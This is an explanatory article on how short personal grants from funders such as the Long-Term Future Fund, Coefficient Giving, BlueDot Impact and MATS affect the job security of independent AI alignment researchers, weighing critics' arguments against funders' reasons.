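# Short grants and job insecurity among independent AI alignment researchers

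## How individual grants work and what renewal involves

Independent AI alignment researchers work without an employer on making AI systems pursue what people intend. They usually live on personal grants, many of which run for six months or a year. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider field in which many others hold jobs at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Much of the grant money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with the resources available. Critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related site with much writing about AI, argue that grants this short wear researchers down and push some capable ones out. Funders have reasons for keeping grants short.

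Independent researchers commonly start in a training programme, where they do research under a mentor, and then apply for money to continue alone. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, lists this path beside company jobs and academic degrees. For years, they usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that started in 2017 and made many small grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field and since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave mainly to organisations. The overview puts the median AI safety grant at $25,000 for the LTFF and $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded the LTFF, providing about 45% of its 2022 money according to *April 2023*, the LTFF's report on the preceding sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

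### What a grant pays for

A personal grant mainly replaces a salary, with extra money for equipment, travel or computing where the work needs it. At the LTFF, a fund manager would often estimate what the applicant could earn in industry for similar work in the place they planned to live, and use roughly 70% of that as a benchmark. The manager approved requests close to the benchmark. For other requests, the manager considered adjusting the amount, and was more willing to lower it than raise it.

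A grant has to cover things that an employer normally provides. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that their grantees got no health insurance, office or operations support, and often had less financial security than employees. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, estimated that self-employed people should be paid 20 to 40% more to make up for insurance, payroll taxes and administration. For example, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000 under the benchmark, which by Habryka's estimate is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $88,000.

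In practice the grantee is self-employed. In *Grantees*, an EA Forum discussion of how recipients arrange their finances, one American paid for a health plan, disability insurance and retirement savings out of pocket, and found grant money considerably worse than the same amount in wages even before counting lost benefits. Another commenter pointed out that American contractors normally have no unemployment insurance. Tax depends on the country. A grantee in Brazil learned from a tax lawyer that the grant was exempt, while an Australian concluded that independent study grants are taxable there. Payments can also arrive in lumps, and one recipient got 26 months of pay in a single calendar year.

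Grants also carry conditions about other income. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which also cover independent study, a grantee who takes a full-time job normally returns the share of the grant that covers the unused time. Temporary paid work pauses the grant for up to six months in total, without adding money. In the guidelines' example, a grantee with $30,000 for six months of full-time study who works 20 hours a week elsewhere for the last two months can either stretch the grant to seven months or return $5,000. Grantees normally can't hold a second grant for the same purpose over the same months unless the other funder means it as a supplement, which makes it hard to build a reserve from overlapping grants.

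### Lengths, amounts and repeat grants

The table shows some grants to individual alignment researchers. The first is from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the second is from the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the fund's late 2021 grants, and the rest are from the April 2023 report.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | 1 year | spring 2021 |
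| John Wentworth | $50,000 | 6 months | late 2021 |
| Jacques Thibodeau | $22,000 | 3 months | June 2022 |
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | 1 year | September 2022 |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | 6 months | September 2022 |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | 6 months | February 2023 |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 1 year | April 2023 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 (half pay) | 2 years | April 2023 |

The LTFF recommended Wentworth's $50,000 grant to a private funder instead of paying it from its own donations. Kosoy's grant covered half a stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half. The most common stipend length in the 2023 report is six months, followed by a year. Three months is also common, and few research stipends last longer than a year.

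Organisations could get much longer commitments. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its grant page, updated in April 2024, now lists the amount as $11,955,246. The grant renewed one from 2016, so CHAI faced one renewal decision where a researcher on yearly grants would have faced four or five. The comparison is loose, since a centre has commitments to staff and students, but the grant shows that the funder had no general objection to long grants.

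For an individual, a renewal usually meant a new application, often with a new project and a new sum. Wentworth received $35,000 in spring 2021 to build tools for testing one hypothesis, then six months of funding for general research, then $180,000 for a year. Turner received $30,000 grants in 2020 and 2021 and a $31,500 supplement to a university fellowship in 2022 before the full year's stipend. Both got more money, for open-ended or full-time work, as their records grew. But the fund kept backing these two, and a list of payments doesn't show who applied again and was refused.

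The LTFF's overall figures combine first requests with renewals, so they do not show how often renewals are accepted. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund paid 327 grants, in biosecurity and other subjects as well as AI, and accepted 37.4% of applications. The rate was 50.0% excluding desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned down at a first look. The median response time was 29 days.

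They also average over a period in which the odds changed. Bergal and colleagues report 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer. Based on the fund's own ratings, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Someone who won a one-year grant in early 2022 and did the work they had promised could therefore have applied for renewal under a standard that their first application would not have met.

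### Where individuals can apply in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has closed. Its managers announced the decision on 11 August 2026, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, appeared the same day (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). In the LTFF's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were also legally complex and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million goes to the successor.

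That successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, accepts applications from individuals. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, with no maximum length. Its managers have declined to promise a response time until they can keep to one, and EA Funds expects to publish a first set of figures before the end of 2026. The fund's stated purpose is to get new projects started, so it is unclear how it will treat a researcher who wants a fourth year of funding for the same line of work.

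Coefficient Giving still funds individuals, mainly to help them enter the field. Its *Career development and transition funding* gives examples ranging from three months of independent study to a one-year sabbatical for a professor. It lists no maximum, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks. Individuals can also apply to a separate programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, but it is not mainly for direct research.

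BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses, has become another sizeable source of funding. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 for full-time work. BlueDot makes a decision in about two weeks and agrees the length of each grant with the recipient. It has awarded $5.3 million in 84 such grants, an average of about $63,000. Recipients send weekly progress updates, but the agreement rules out any employment or contractor relationship. BlueDot's *Grants* lists smaller awards of up to $20,000.

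Lightcone Commons may be the option least tied to a career stage. It is a new platform where evaluators recommend charities, companies and individuals to wealthy donors. Its organizers expect to direct about $20 million to recipients in the first round and hope to hold another round every three months.

Fellowships now fund some of the same work as individual grants. MATS, a research fellowship in AI alignment and security, pays $1,250 a week for 12 weeks and adds housing, an office, mentors and a computing budget. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and over 80% of them get in. That rate describes one step near the start of a career and doesn't show what happens when the extension ends. More than 527 researchers have passed through MATS since late 2021. Other programmes also run for a fixed term. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* for outside researchers runs from 14 September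 2026 to 5 February 2027, and Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* advertised nine weeks in London for a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000.

It is hard to say how far fellowships have replaced personal grants, because no current public figures show how many alignment researchers live on each or how long the average personal grant now lasts. The programmes' terms show that newcomers have several places to apply, most of which offer structure and support, but the terms for people some years into independent work are much vaguer.

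### Length, renewal probability and notice

Three things affect how secure a grantee is, and people often confuse them when arguing about short grants. Grant length is the period that a single grant pays for. Renewal probability is the chance that a grantee who reapplies gets another grant. Notice is the time between when a grantee learns the renewal decision and when the current money runs out. A funder can often change one without changing the others, though a very short grant limits how much notice the funder can give.

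Suppose, purely as an illustration, that grants last a year and that each renewal has an 80% chance, whatever came before. The first year is certain. To have money through the end of year three, the researcher must win two renewals:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%.

Expected funded time is the sum of the chances of reaching each successive year:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

The spread around that average is wide. One in five researchers stops after the first year, and about a third continue past the fifth.

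If grants last six months and the chance of renewal stays at 80%, three years of work takes five renewals, the chance of winning them all falls to about 33%, and expected funded time halves to two and a half years. But a funder who decides twice as often may well be less likely to refuse each time. If each six-month renewal had about an 89.4% chance, the chance of winning two in a row would again be 80%, and expected funded time would be about 4.7 years, close to the original five. In this arithmetic, shorter grants make careers much shorter only if the chance of each renewal doesn't rise as grants get shorter.

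The actual chance of winning another grant also varies. One participant in *Grantees* argued that winning a grant one year is strong evidence that a researcher can win one the next, since they will have more experience and better connections. Another thought this was overstated for first grants, because a funder may reasonably pay for a trial with only a 20% chance of revealing someone exceptional. The same person advised people on three-month or one-year grants not to count on the security of an ordinary job unless their funder had explicitly assured them of it.

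Timing is a separate problem, and a second illustration isolates it. Someone who applies six months before a one-year grant ends has six months of work to show. Someone who applies three months before a six-month grant ends has three. If the funder takes a month to decide, close to the LTFF's old median, the first person gets five months' notice and the second gets two. In general:

work to show + notice = grant length − decision time.

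If a renewal decision takes a month, a researcher on a one-year grant has eleven months to split between producing results before applying and having notice of the decision before the money runs out, while a researcher on a six-month grant has only five. A six-month grantee who waits until they have five months of results before applying will get the decision on the day the money runs out.

Fixed application rounds make the timing harder still, because the grantee can't choose when to apply. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried a round with a deadline of 15 February, answers by 31 March and most payments by 30 April. A researcher whose grant ended on 30 April could count on a month's notice, but one whose grant ended in mid-March might have heard two weeks after the money stopped and then waited up to another month for payment.

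## What critics say short grants cost, and the evidence

In 2023 Ryan Carey asked on the EA Forum whether funders should support people for more years at a time. He had heard that individuals and organisations with strong track records still applied one year at a time, because funders refused them longer grants or they expected a refusal. He argued that grants of two to five years would save grantees time on applications and evaluators time on reviews, and would let grantees plan further ahead. He thought the biggest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older, and even more if they are raising children. In his view, effective altruism had done better on salaries and offices than on stability. He also suspected that grantmakers overlooked this problem, since most of them have nearly permanent jobs.

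Providing job security might cost funders little. Carey wrote that some people who had gone years without a refusal still had to apply every year, even though they would probably return any money they didn't need. He limited his claim to people with such records. When a commenter pointed out that newcomers often change direction, Carey agreed that one-year grants seemed fine for them. His case is hard to test because much of the available evidence concerns newcomers.

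### Time spent applying and waiting

Writing applications seems to take little time, at least for a researcher whom funders already like. John Wentworth, whom the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) backed repeatedly, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that each application took about a day of his attention and that he usually got an answer in about a month. At that rate, two applications a year would take up less than 1% of his working time. He expected to make about $90,000 in 2021, chose his own research agenda and recommended the job to others.

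The form was quick partly because Wentworth had already explained his strategy and ideas on LessWrong, which took far longer. But an alignment researcher has to explain their work publicly however long their grant is, so little of that effort is due to short grants. The effect on reviewers' workload is harder to judge, because the LTFF's figures don't separate renewals from first requests.

Waiting for a decision or payment seems to cause applicants more trouble than writing the application. In the discussion under Carey's post, Michael Dickens said that grantmakers and other reviewers all seemed to take three to six months. Linch, a manager at the LTFF, said that the fund's median was much shorter and that its managers wanted to speed up their slowest decisions. Another participant had been approved by a different programme, Lightspeed Grants, within a week but was still waiting for the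 money two months later. For someone living on a grant, one very late decision can matter more than a short median wait.

JJ Hepburn made a similar complaint in *Uncommon career advice*, after announcing the closure of AI Safety Support, an organisation that coached newcomers to the field. Hepburn compared waiting for a decision to using a taxi app that gives the average wait over the past year but doesn't show the driver's progress. A fund could fix much of this without making grants longer, by telling applicants where they stand.

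### Planning ahead

One commenter in Carey's thread found yearly renewal costly and stressful, and said it made it hard to commit to longer-term plans. James Herbert relayed the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, from a colleague in India who had been the second person hired at GFI India, a new nonprofit with roughly five years of initial funding. The colleague felt that this funding had transformed the group's ability to build and carry out a vision, and noticed the difference after moving to a programme with similar aims and far less stability. This is a favourable memory of one organisation outside AI, but it describes the benefit Carey had in mind.

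Advance notice that funding will end can matter as much as the length of the grant. A researcher who posts as porby misjudged the funding situation, applied late, was rejected, and had to stop safety research for a time. The researcher was in no danger of homelessness and described the harm as lost productivity. With six months' warning, porby wrote, "there are things I can do to compensate." A six-month grant is too short to allow that much warning.

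Planning also depends on knowing what a funder wants. One participant, who had a grant from Open Philanthropy, thought few of the funder's grantees knew what would get them more funding or when they would hear back. The participant said this problem began with the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism. Another commenter thought a continuing relationship with a trusted grantmaker could provide most of the benefits of a longer grant, since both sides would expect the funding to continue unless something went badly wrong.

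### Career security and the people who left

S.E. Montgomery gave the most direct support for Carey's main point, saying that job security was "a huge reason" for moving away from grant funding. Other grantees often made the same complaint. Montgomery thought even two-year grants would have been a big improvement. Short grants also keep some people from applying, such as parents, people supporting relatives and people with large mortgages.

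Jackson Wagner was weighing that kind of decision. A friend had suggested that Wagner win a grant and become a full-time researcher and writer, which Wagner found enticing but "somewhat insane". Wagner started the EA Forum discussion of grantees' finances by asking whether grants are a viable option for someone mid-career who wants a stable home to raise a family in.

The answers were mixed. One recipient had stayed in an old job until the first one-year grant was final. Every renewal since had arrived well before the previous money ran out, but the recipient pointed out that this was a sample of one. Another, who had received three grants to build a project, thought that the skills and exposure could make up for the stress of having no long-term job, but admitted that this was easier to say with few responsibilities beyond their own wellbeing.

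After Hepburn announced the closure of AI Safety Support and commented on the LTFF, several people told Hepburn about their own dealings with funders. Some had received funding a couple of times, but bad experiences had led them not to reapply and to leave their work. These cases are closer to the proven researchers in Carey's argument than most of the others. But the bad experiences could as easily have been slow or unexplained decisions as short grants, and Hepburn doesn't say how many people left.

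In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the LessWrong user rmoehn describes leaving the field after the LTFF and another fund rejected applications for more funding. In four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, rmoehn had nine months of funding, between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. rmoehn had settled on $5,000 a month, but being self-employed, also had to pay social insurance and save for periods without funding out of that. rmoehn blamed nobody else for the outcome, judged that the results hadn't been obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and regretted not building relationships with people who could have vouched for the work.

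A longer first grant would have postponed rmoehn's rejection and might have given the research time to improve, but it might equally have paid for another year of work that still convinced no one. Of these departures, only Montgomery's clearly resulted from grant length. porby had too little notice, rmoehn failed to win a renewal, and Hepburn's contacts may have been reacting to how funders treated them.

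Carey's suspicion about grantmakers fits what is known about their circumstances. Linch said that most managers at EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, had other day jobs and earned about $60 an hour for their grantmaking, so few of them can have depended on it for a living. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay on recruiting experienced people into public-interest work, argues that funders already give their own staff the security their grantees lack. But the LTFF's managers had acknowledged that their grantees had less financial security, and still kept most grants to a year or less.

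### Going back to an earlier career

Adam Shimi, who received a one-year LTFF grant in 2021, argued that year that short grants could harm researchers even after the money ran out. Shimi wrote that a first grant was quite easy to get, but that the field had no real plan for what came next. In Shimi's view, paying for a project makes sense if someone can leave their job, do the project and go back. But an alignment researcher may need at least a year of study before starting the project, and after two years away may have almost no chance of returning to their former career. The alternative was to win a grant every year for perhaps ten years, which would be very stressful and might not be possible.

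In the months after FTX collapsed, a researcher at FAR AI, an alignment nonprofit, worried on LessWrong that people whose independent research fails would have little to show for a couple of years on their CV. A mediocre PhD would at least give them a title that helps in many later jobs. The researcher also thought independent work was a poor way to become a senior researcher, because it usually comes without supervision or experienced colleagues.

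Others thought it would be easier to return to mainstream work. Another independent researcher in that LessWrong discussion felt they had given up both income and career capital, but said they could return to mainstream machine learning and remained in alignment research out of a sense of duty. In the discussion Wagner started, a commenter expected most independent researchers to have reasonable options elsewhere, since their skills tend to pay well outside effective altruism. The risk probably depends on the work, since a programmer who has spent two years training models can explain that time to an employer more easily than someone who has spent it on the theory of agency.

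Longer grants wouldn't remove this risk, and they could make it worse by keeping people away from their old careers for longer. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* calls separately for at least two years of project funding, reasonable pay, and roles that look impressive to a later employer. A five-year grant to work alone would provide the lasting funding but might do little to impress a later employer.

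### Burnout and the argument over its cause

In 2026 Julian Hazell highlighted on the EA Forum a survey that Spencer Greenberg had discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It covered about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 54% reported anxiety or worry. Just over half said such problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and the usual complaint was long-running strain.

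The survey's respondents were self-selected, and people with problems may have been more likely to respond. The reported results don't compare grantees with employees, or people on six-month grants with people on longer ones, so they can't show that short funding caused any of the strain.

People replying to Hazell argued about the cause. One commenter compared the results with figures for early-career academics, found with a chatbot's help. In one of those surveys, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The commenter suspected that AI safety workers were blaming fears about humanity's fate for distress that came largely from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers.

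Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is known for poor pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. The commenter argued that AI safety is comparatively well funded and free of those pressures, so similar levels of distress suggest that working on catastrophic risks is itself a source of distress.

In response, someone disputed the idea that AI safety jobs are secure, citing a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026 and an estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025. The two numbers measure different things, since many places last only a few months, but they make temporary work look common. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed AI safety or governance fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. The person compared this to a string of postdocs with shorter contracts,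 but accepted that existential risk might still contribute to the strain.

The challenge weakens the case for a special burden, but it does not prove that job insecurity is the cause. A better test would compare people who work on the same problems and hold similar views about the risks, some in permanent jobs and some on short grants.

Other shortages may matter more than money. An organiser asked 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety, or hoped to, to rate obstacles from 0 to 5. The lack of well-paid local jobs averaged 3.11 and the lack of mentorship 3.03, compared with 2.47 for navigating the funding system and 2.24 for financial limits. Two thirds said they often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. More than half didn't yet work in the field, so the ratings mainly reflect the difficulty of getting in.

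### What happened after one MATS cohort

MATS surveyed people moving from a programme to individual grants, asking the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme about obstacles to a career in AI safety. By the end of the programme, funding was the second most common obstacle, after a thin publication record, and more people named it than at the start. MATS offered two explanations. Fewer mentors had hired participants straight after the programme than in the previous summer, and everyone had started with a fresh stipend, which made funding easy to overlook.

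The LTFF funded 30 of the 42 participants who applied to it to continue into the extension. That 71% acceptance rate was about twice the fund's overall rate in the preceding period. Five others already had grant money they could use. The extension was planned to last about four months, so those who took part soon had to find something else.

Near the end of the extension, 16 of the 36 participants answered questions about their plans. Between 30 and 50% raised concerns about funding and stability, and most of those considering independent research worried about how stable it would be. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 people. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no job. MATS called the three cases a partial failure to prepare people for life after the programme, and also pointed to a shortage of positions.

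The group was so small that one different answer would change a result by more than five percentage points, and people who did well may have been more willing to reply. The figures also don't show whether a longer grant would have helped the three who were out of work. They do show that winning the next grant didn't necessarily lead to a lasting position, and that this cohort found the grant easier to get.

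### When the money stops: evidence from US science

The best measurements of the effects of funding gaps come from medical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories funded by the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. They linked universities' payment records to staff members' earnings and tax records, then compared how careers changed in labs whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days and in labs whose funding continued.

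When a lab's only R01 lapsed, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States. This 40% increase implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. About half of the people pushed out of work appear to have left the country permanently. Tham and colleagues found no such effect on faculty or on staff in labs with more than one grant.

Independent researchers, like the staff of a single-grant lab, have no other funding to rely on when a renewal arrives late. The lack of an effect in better-funded labs suggests that a second source of funding protects people. Independent researchers have difficulty getting one when funders restrict overlapping grants, as Open Philanthropy's guidelines do.

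However, the size of the effect doesn't carry over to alignment researchers. The lab staff were employees who depended on someone else's application, and many alignment researchers can find work in software. The study's main measure would also miss the loss that worries the critics, because an alignment researcher who gave up and joined an ordinary technology company would count as employed.

Nor does the study compare long grants with short ones. An R01 usually runs for several years, so its results show that a gap can do harm even when grants are long. Short grants add risk by creating more renewal dates at which a gap can open. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each renewal has a 5% chance of leaving a researcher without money for a month. Over five years, someone on one-year grants faces four renewals and someone on six-month grants faces nine:

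1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%, and 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

Someone with a single five-year grant would face no such gap until the grant ended. But if the funder cut the chance of a gap at each renewal from 5% to 1%, the researcher on six-month grants would have about a 9% chance of a gap in five years. That is less than half the risk for the researcher on one-year grants at the original 5% rate.

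## Why funders keep grants short, and the replies

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) have given the fullest public account of why independent researchers can't count on long support. They mostly discussed renewals and the merits of independent work, and addressed grant length largely by implication. Other reasons come from people who debated the question on the forums, including a few who give out money themselves.

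### Betting on unproven people

At a public question-and-answer session held by the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, one participant had noticed few second or third grants to individuals, and worried that recipients would drift back to academia or established organisations when their money ran out. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, replied that it was happy to renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. In its grant round at the time, the fund renewed its support for Robert Miles, first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, first funded in November 2019. But Gleave expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for a career change or a one-off project.

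Gleave also said that the bar for renewals tended to be higher. The fund practised hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few large successes. Such a fund has no reason to keep paying for a project that has clearly failed. Gleave thought backing long shots was especially useful because employers avoid such risks. Firing people hurts morale, and interns take up a lot of supervisors' time, so employers pass over candidates who might turn out either excellent or poor. A period of funded work gives those candidates a portfolio to show.

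Thomas Larsen, later a guest manager at the fund, described the same approach on LessWrong. The LTFF was often keen to pay people for about six months to try alignment research, at its usual 70% of industry pay, and could then continue supporting those who did well. The discount was mainly meant to deter people who just wanted the money. It usually stayed in place after a successful trial, though managers made exceptions. Someone whose alternative job paid $50,000 might get that much or more, while someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of it.

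Some simple arithmetic shows why trials appeal to a funder. Imagine that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and that a fund backs ten newcomers, two of whom will turn out well. Three-year grants for all ten cost $3 million. One-year grants for all ten, followed by two more years for the two who do well, cost $1.4 million, a saving of 53%. In general:

share saved = (1 − p) × (years left after the trial ÷ total years),

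where p is the proportion of people who do well. If the fund instead backs ten researchers with strong records and nine of them do well, the saving falls to about 7%. The numbers are invented, but they support Ryan Carey's view that one-year grants suit beginners and are hard to justify for people with a record.

The saving also depends on how much a trial reveals. Six-month trials would cost less, at $1 million for the same two researchers, but only if both have enough to show by then. If one doesn't and the fund drops them, it will have spent $750,000 to find and support one good researcher, compared with $700,000 for each of two with one-year trials. Adam Shimi's estimate that an alignment researcher may need a year of study before starting a project suggests that six months will often be too short.

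A commenter in Carey's thread, rime, worried instead that funders reward work that is easy to explain. If a project's value is unrelated to how easily a funder can understand it, only 1% of projects will be in the top 10% for both, so a funder who insists on both will turn down nine in ten of the most valuable projects. rime left open whether the two are unrelated. The problem affects first grants too, but a researcher on yearly grants faces it every year.

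### Independent work as a bridge to a job

Gleave thought it was hard for people to do great work alone. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit someone before he funded them for long-term independent research. He was glad to fund a "bridge" for people who weren't quite ready to be hired, but he believed that organisations offered big advantages in structure and mentoring, and that independence made it harder to return to a traditional career. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers.

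Linda Linsefors replied that there weren't enough jobs. Linsefors argued that entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether someone could have done the work well, and added that the founders of the field's research organisations had also started without mentors in AI safety. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed about the shortage and gave it as one reason for her interest in funding independent work. Gleave largely accepted the point and had seen extremely talented people fail to get into AI PhD programmes, but he still didn't want a large share of the field to work independently for the long term.

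A funder who shares Gleave's view still has to decide how long to support researchers before they find jobs. He was thinking of people who would probably become employable within a few years, and a six-month grant covers only a small part of that time. Funding for the rest depends on renewals, for which he said the bar was higher. MATS also cited a shortage of positions when some of its former participants ended up without work.

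Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, seems to have published no general policy on the length of its grants to individuals. The closest is a LessWrong comment by Mathieu Putz, a staff member, about its career development and transition programme. These grants were one-off by default, and most lasted less than a year, with PhD funding the main exception. Staff sometimes warned people funded for independent research that a renewal was unlikely. Putz thought this was reasonable because recipients knew the terms in advance, and guessed that most found paid positions within a year. Another participant pointed out that few organisations had the money to hire, and advised people planning a large career change to negotiate for two or three years of funding.

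The careers that Coefficient Giving describes on its website fit the idea of a grant as a bridge. Bryce Cai used a grant for three to six months of career transition to take an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then offered him a full-time job. He estimated that the move would otherwise have taken several months longer. Cecil Abungu received two grants, one for a year of exploring AI governance and another for a PhD. Funders naturally choose successes for such pages, so these cases don't show how many recipients found work.

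At least one Open Philanthropy programme, the Century Fellowship, could fund individuals for much longer. According to Coefficient Giving, fellows who had done good work could receive two more years of funding, and those who left were paid for another three months.

### Too few people to review grantees

Oliver Habryka said in the 2020 session that the LTFF didn't have enough staff to evaluate organisations continuously and hold them to account. He was thinking of a new group whose budget might grow to $1 million a year, so his comment is weak support for giving individuals short grants. Gleave's remarks apply to individuals more directly. He said many of the fund's grants were too small to be worth evaluating in detail. All recipients had to submit progress reports, but managers examined a recipient's past work closely only when they applied for a renewal.

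The workload grew over the next few years. In another question session, hosted in 2023 by Linchuan Zhang, the manager who posts as Linch, Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At an acceptance rate of about 37%, that would mean roughly 670 applications a year, with about four staff hours for each if a full-time year is 1,800 hours. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantmakers had very little spare capacity and that only one person there worked full-time on grants for technical AI safety.

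Four hours isn't enough to assess an application and also agree on what the researcher must achieve to be funded again. When someone asked in 2020 whether managers wrote down forecasts of how grants would turn out, Habryka said they hadn't. When he tried forecasting for his own work at LessWrong, a useful set of forecasts usually took him five to ten hours. Without written forecasts or something similar, a grantee has to guess what will count as success.

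An end date is convenient for an overstretched fund because the money stops unless somebody decides to continue it. But renewals also take staff time. If a fund supports 30 researchers who all reapply, it considers 60 renewals a year with six-month grants, 30 with one-year grants and 10 with three-year grants. A fund short of evaluators therefore has reason to give short grants only to people whose work needs checking that often.

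### Money raised a year at a time

A fund can't safely promise money it hasn't raised, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) often had little in hand. In its May 2021 report, the LTFF expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year. To fill the gap in its budget, it had applied to another fund for $1 million to $1.5 million and hoped for further donations.

Money became especially tight in 2023. According to EA Funds, donations to the LTFF had been falling for a year. The fund was spending about $1 million a month that spring, and Bergal and colleagues report that it had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, enough for about one more month. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, published that July, John Wentworth wrote that alignment funders had struggled for years to find enough promising people and projects, but now lacked the money to support the ones they found.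 One commenter traced the change to FTX, whose money had encouraged people to start projects and enter the field. After FTX collapsed, some promised grants never arrived, and the remaining funders received far more applications than they could support.

The shortage eased in September. Linch (2023) reported that the LTFF had about $3.3 million in new money, including matching funds from Open Philanthropy, and would not be very short of money for roughly the next six months. That was still far too little to promise many people three years of support. James Herbert said that the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants programme had briefly allowed two-year renewals but dropped them because its own funding was uncertain.

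Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, wrote in Carey's thread that donors criticise funds that seem to be holding on to money. Donors also change their minds about what to support, as Chen had done.

Building a reserve large enough for long grants is a one-time cost. A fund that raises $3 million a year can support 30 researchers on one-year grants of $100,000. If it switches to three-year grants and sets aside the full amount for each, it can support 10 researchers in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 again from the third year on. From then on, it ends every year with $3 million reserved for future work. Donors might well object to a reserve of that size. S.E. Montgomery, the former grantee, thought funds could avoid the problem by explaining the change to donors.

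Money may be less of an obstacle from now on, because the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the seven pledges would be worth about $38 billion, and the company's value has risen a great deal since. Employees have also pledged shares, and some early investors have ties to effective altruism. But the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety.

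A large foundation with years of money behind it has never had much reason to limit itself to one-year commitments. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI a five-year grant. Small funds still have reason to limit themselves this way, at least until donors commit money to them for several years. The LTFF is passing roughly $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, enough to support only three researchers for three years at $100,000 a year each.

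Giving out more money will also take more people. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving recently estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out more than $140 million in 2025 and had three grant investigators late that year. If donations grow faster than the number of evaluators, funders will find it harder to justify spending evaluators' time on yearly reviews of researchers who have already proved themselves.

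### Keeping money free for newcomers

Chen's main objection to long grants is that a funder that commits $300,000 to a senior researcher for three years can't give the second and third years' money to a newcomer who might do better work. This objection would apply even to a fund with ample money. Chen also observed that some of the most secure jobs, such as government posts, tenured professorships and positions at big technology companies, seemed to be among the least productive per person.

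Montgomery asked for evidence of this and cited research linking job insecurity to lower productivity and worse health. Carey objected that the best people doing altruistic work should be better rewarded than people in other careers, which would be hard without job security. Chen answered that the aim was to let funders choose the best people each year, not to make anyone insecure.

Chen compared grants with American jobs, most of which employers can end at any time. But a commenter called Larks pointed out that many people would prefer a job with two weeks' notice to a one-year contract with an invitation to reapply, even though the contract legally guarantees about 50 more weeks of pay. Carey explained that the employee is more likely to have an income several years later and doesn't have to apply for it.

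How much newcomers lose from longer grants depends on how many existing grantees the funder would have kept anyway. If the $3 million fund gives one-year grants to 30 researchers and renews 80% of them each year, six places open annually. With three-year grants, ten grants end each year. If the fund is equally strict over the whole three years, it renews about half of those ten (0.8³ ≈ 51%), which opens about five places, roughly one fewer per year for newcomers. The larger drawback is that some researchers whom the fund would have dropped after one year stay for two more.

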